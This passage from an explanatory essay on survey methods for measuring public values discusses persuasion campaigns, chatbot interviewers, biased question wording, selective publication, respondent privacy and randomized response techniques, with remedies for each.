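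It is harder to say when such influence distorts a measurement. Everyone's values come partly from other people, so influence alone does not make a survey inaccurate. If a conversation with a chatbot leads a man to care more about relieving patients' pain, and he still does a year later, then his values have changed. A survey that records the change is accurate even if whoever persuaded him behaved badly, for example by lying.

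An opinion change that fades isn't necessarily a distortion either, since most changes in the Dallas deliberative poll faded too. But participants there heard both sides and knew what they had joined, unlike the targets of a hidden campaign timed to a survey. A reasonable test is whether people keep their new view after learning who tried to persuade them, why, and which claims were false. The official could test a random part of her sample this way. She could also measure opinion several times over a year, so that a campaign would have to last all year to affect every result.

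Chatbot interviews need particular care because a chatbot can persuade respondents while asking them what they value. An official running such a survey could randomly assign respondents to models from different companies and check whether the answers differ by model. The official should also keep the transcripts, with respondents' consent, for outsiders to inspect.

### Distortion by the people who measure

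An organisation that measures values can get the answer it wants without faking anything. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 46 per cent of Americans thought their country should forbid public speeches against democracy. When he asked a similar sample whether the country should allow such speeches, 62 per cent said no. A government could justify either more or less censorship by choosing between these questions. Similarly, if the official doesn't mention the cancer patients, nearly everybody will agree that the health service should relieve severe pain.

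She can also choose what to publish. Suppose exactly half the public supports a policy, and she commissions 20 separate surveys of 1,000 people. Chance alone will make the results differ, and the most favourable will typically show about 53 per cent support. If she publishes only that one, her report will wrongly suggest that a majority supports the policy, even though its figures are accurate.

Independent checks of the data, like those on Britain's new health values, would not detect this unless the checkers knew about the other 19 surveys. The official should register every survey publicly before it starts, with its questions and planned analysis, and publish all the results. Supporters and opponents of the pain drug could each write a version of the main question, and she could give each version to a random half of the sample. If the two halves answer differently, readers can see how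 much depends on the wording.

### Records of what each person values

Publishing everyone's answers without names lets critics check the official's calculations, but it can endanger respondents, because somebody may work out who gave which answers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. Answers about values can identify people too. Twenty-one questions with six possible answers each allow about 22 quadrillion combinations, so an employer who had once given a job applicant the same questionnaire might recognize her answers in the published data.

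A record of one person's values is useful to anyone who wants to influence or punish her. A campaign could choose the argument most likely to persuade her, and a repressive government could look for people who rate obedience low. If respondents fear such uses, they will give safer answers, and the survey will be less accurate.

Researchers can estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without learning who holds it. In a version of a method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each respondent tosses a coin in private. On heads she says yes whatever she thinks, and on tails she answers truthfully. Nobody who sees her yes can tell whether she meant it. If 65 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 per cent hold the view. To be as precise as honest answers to a direct question, the survey would need more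 than four times as many people. Some respondents may also refuse to say yes to something they reject.

For data that researchers have already collected, the official can publish totals and let approved critics analyse the full records on a secure computer. Even totals can expose people in small groups. If only two wheelchair users live in a district and the report gives their average answer, each can work out what the other said. Leaving out the average protects them but also hides what they value, so the official should combine districts until the group is large enough to publish its average.
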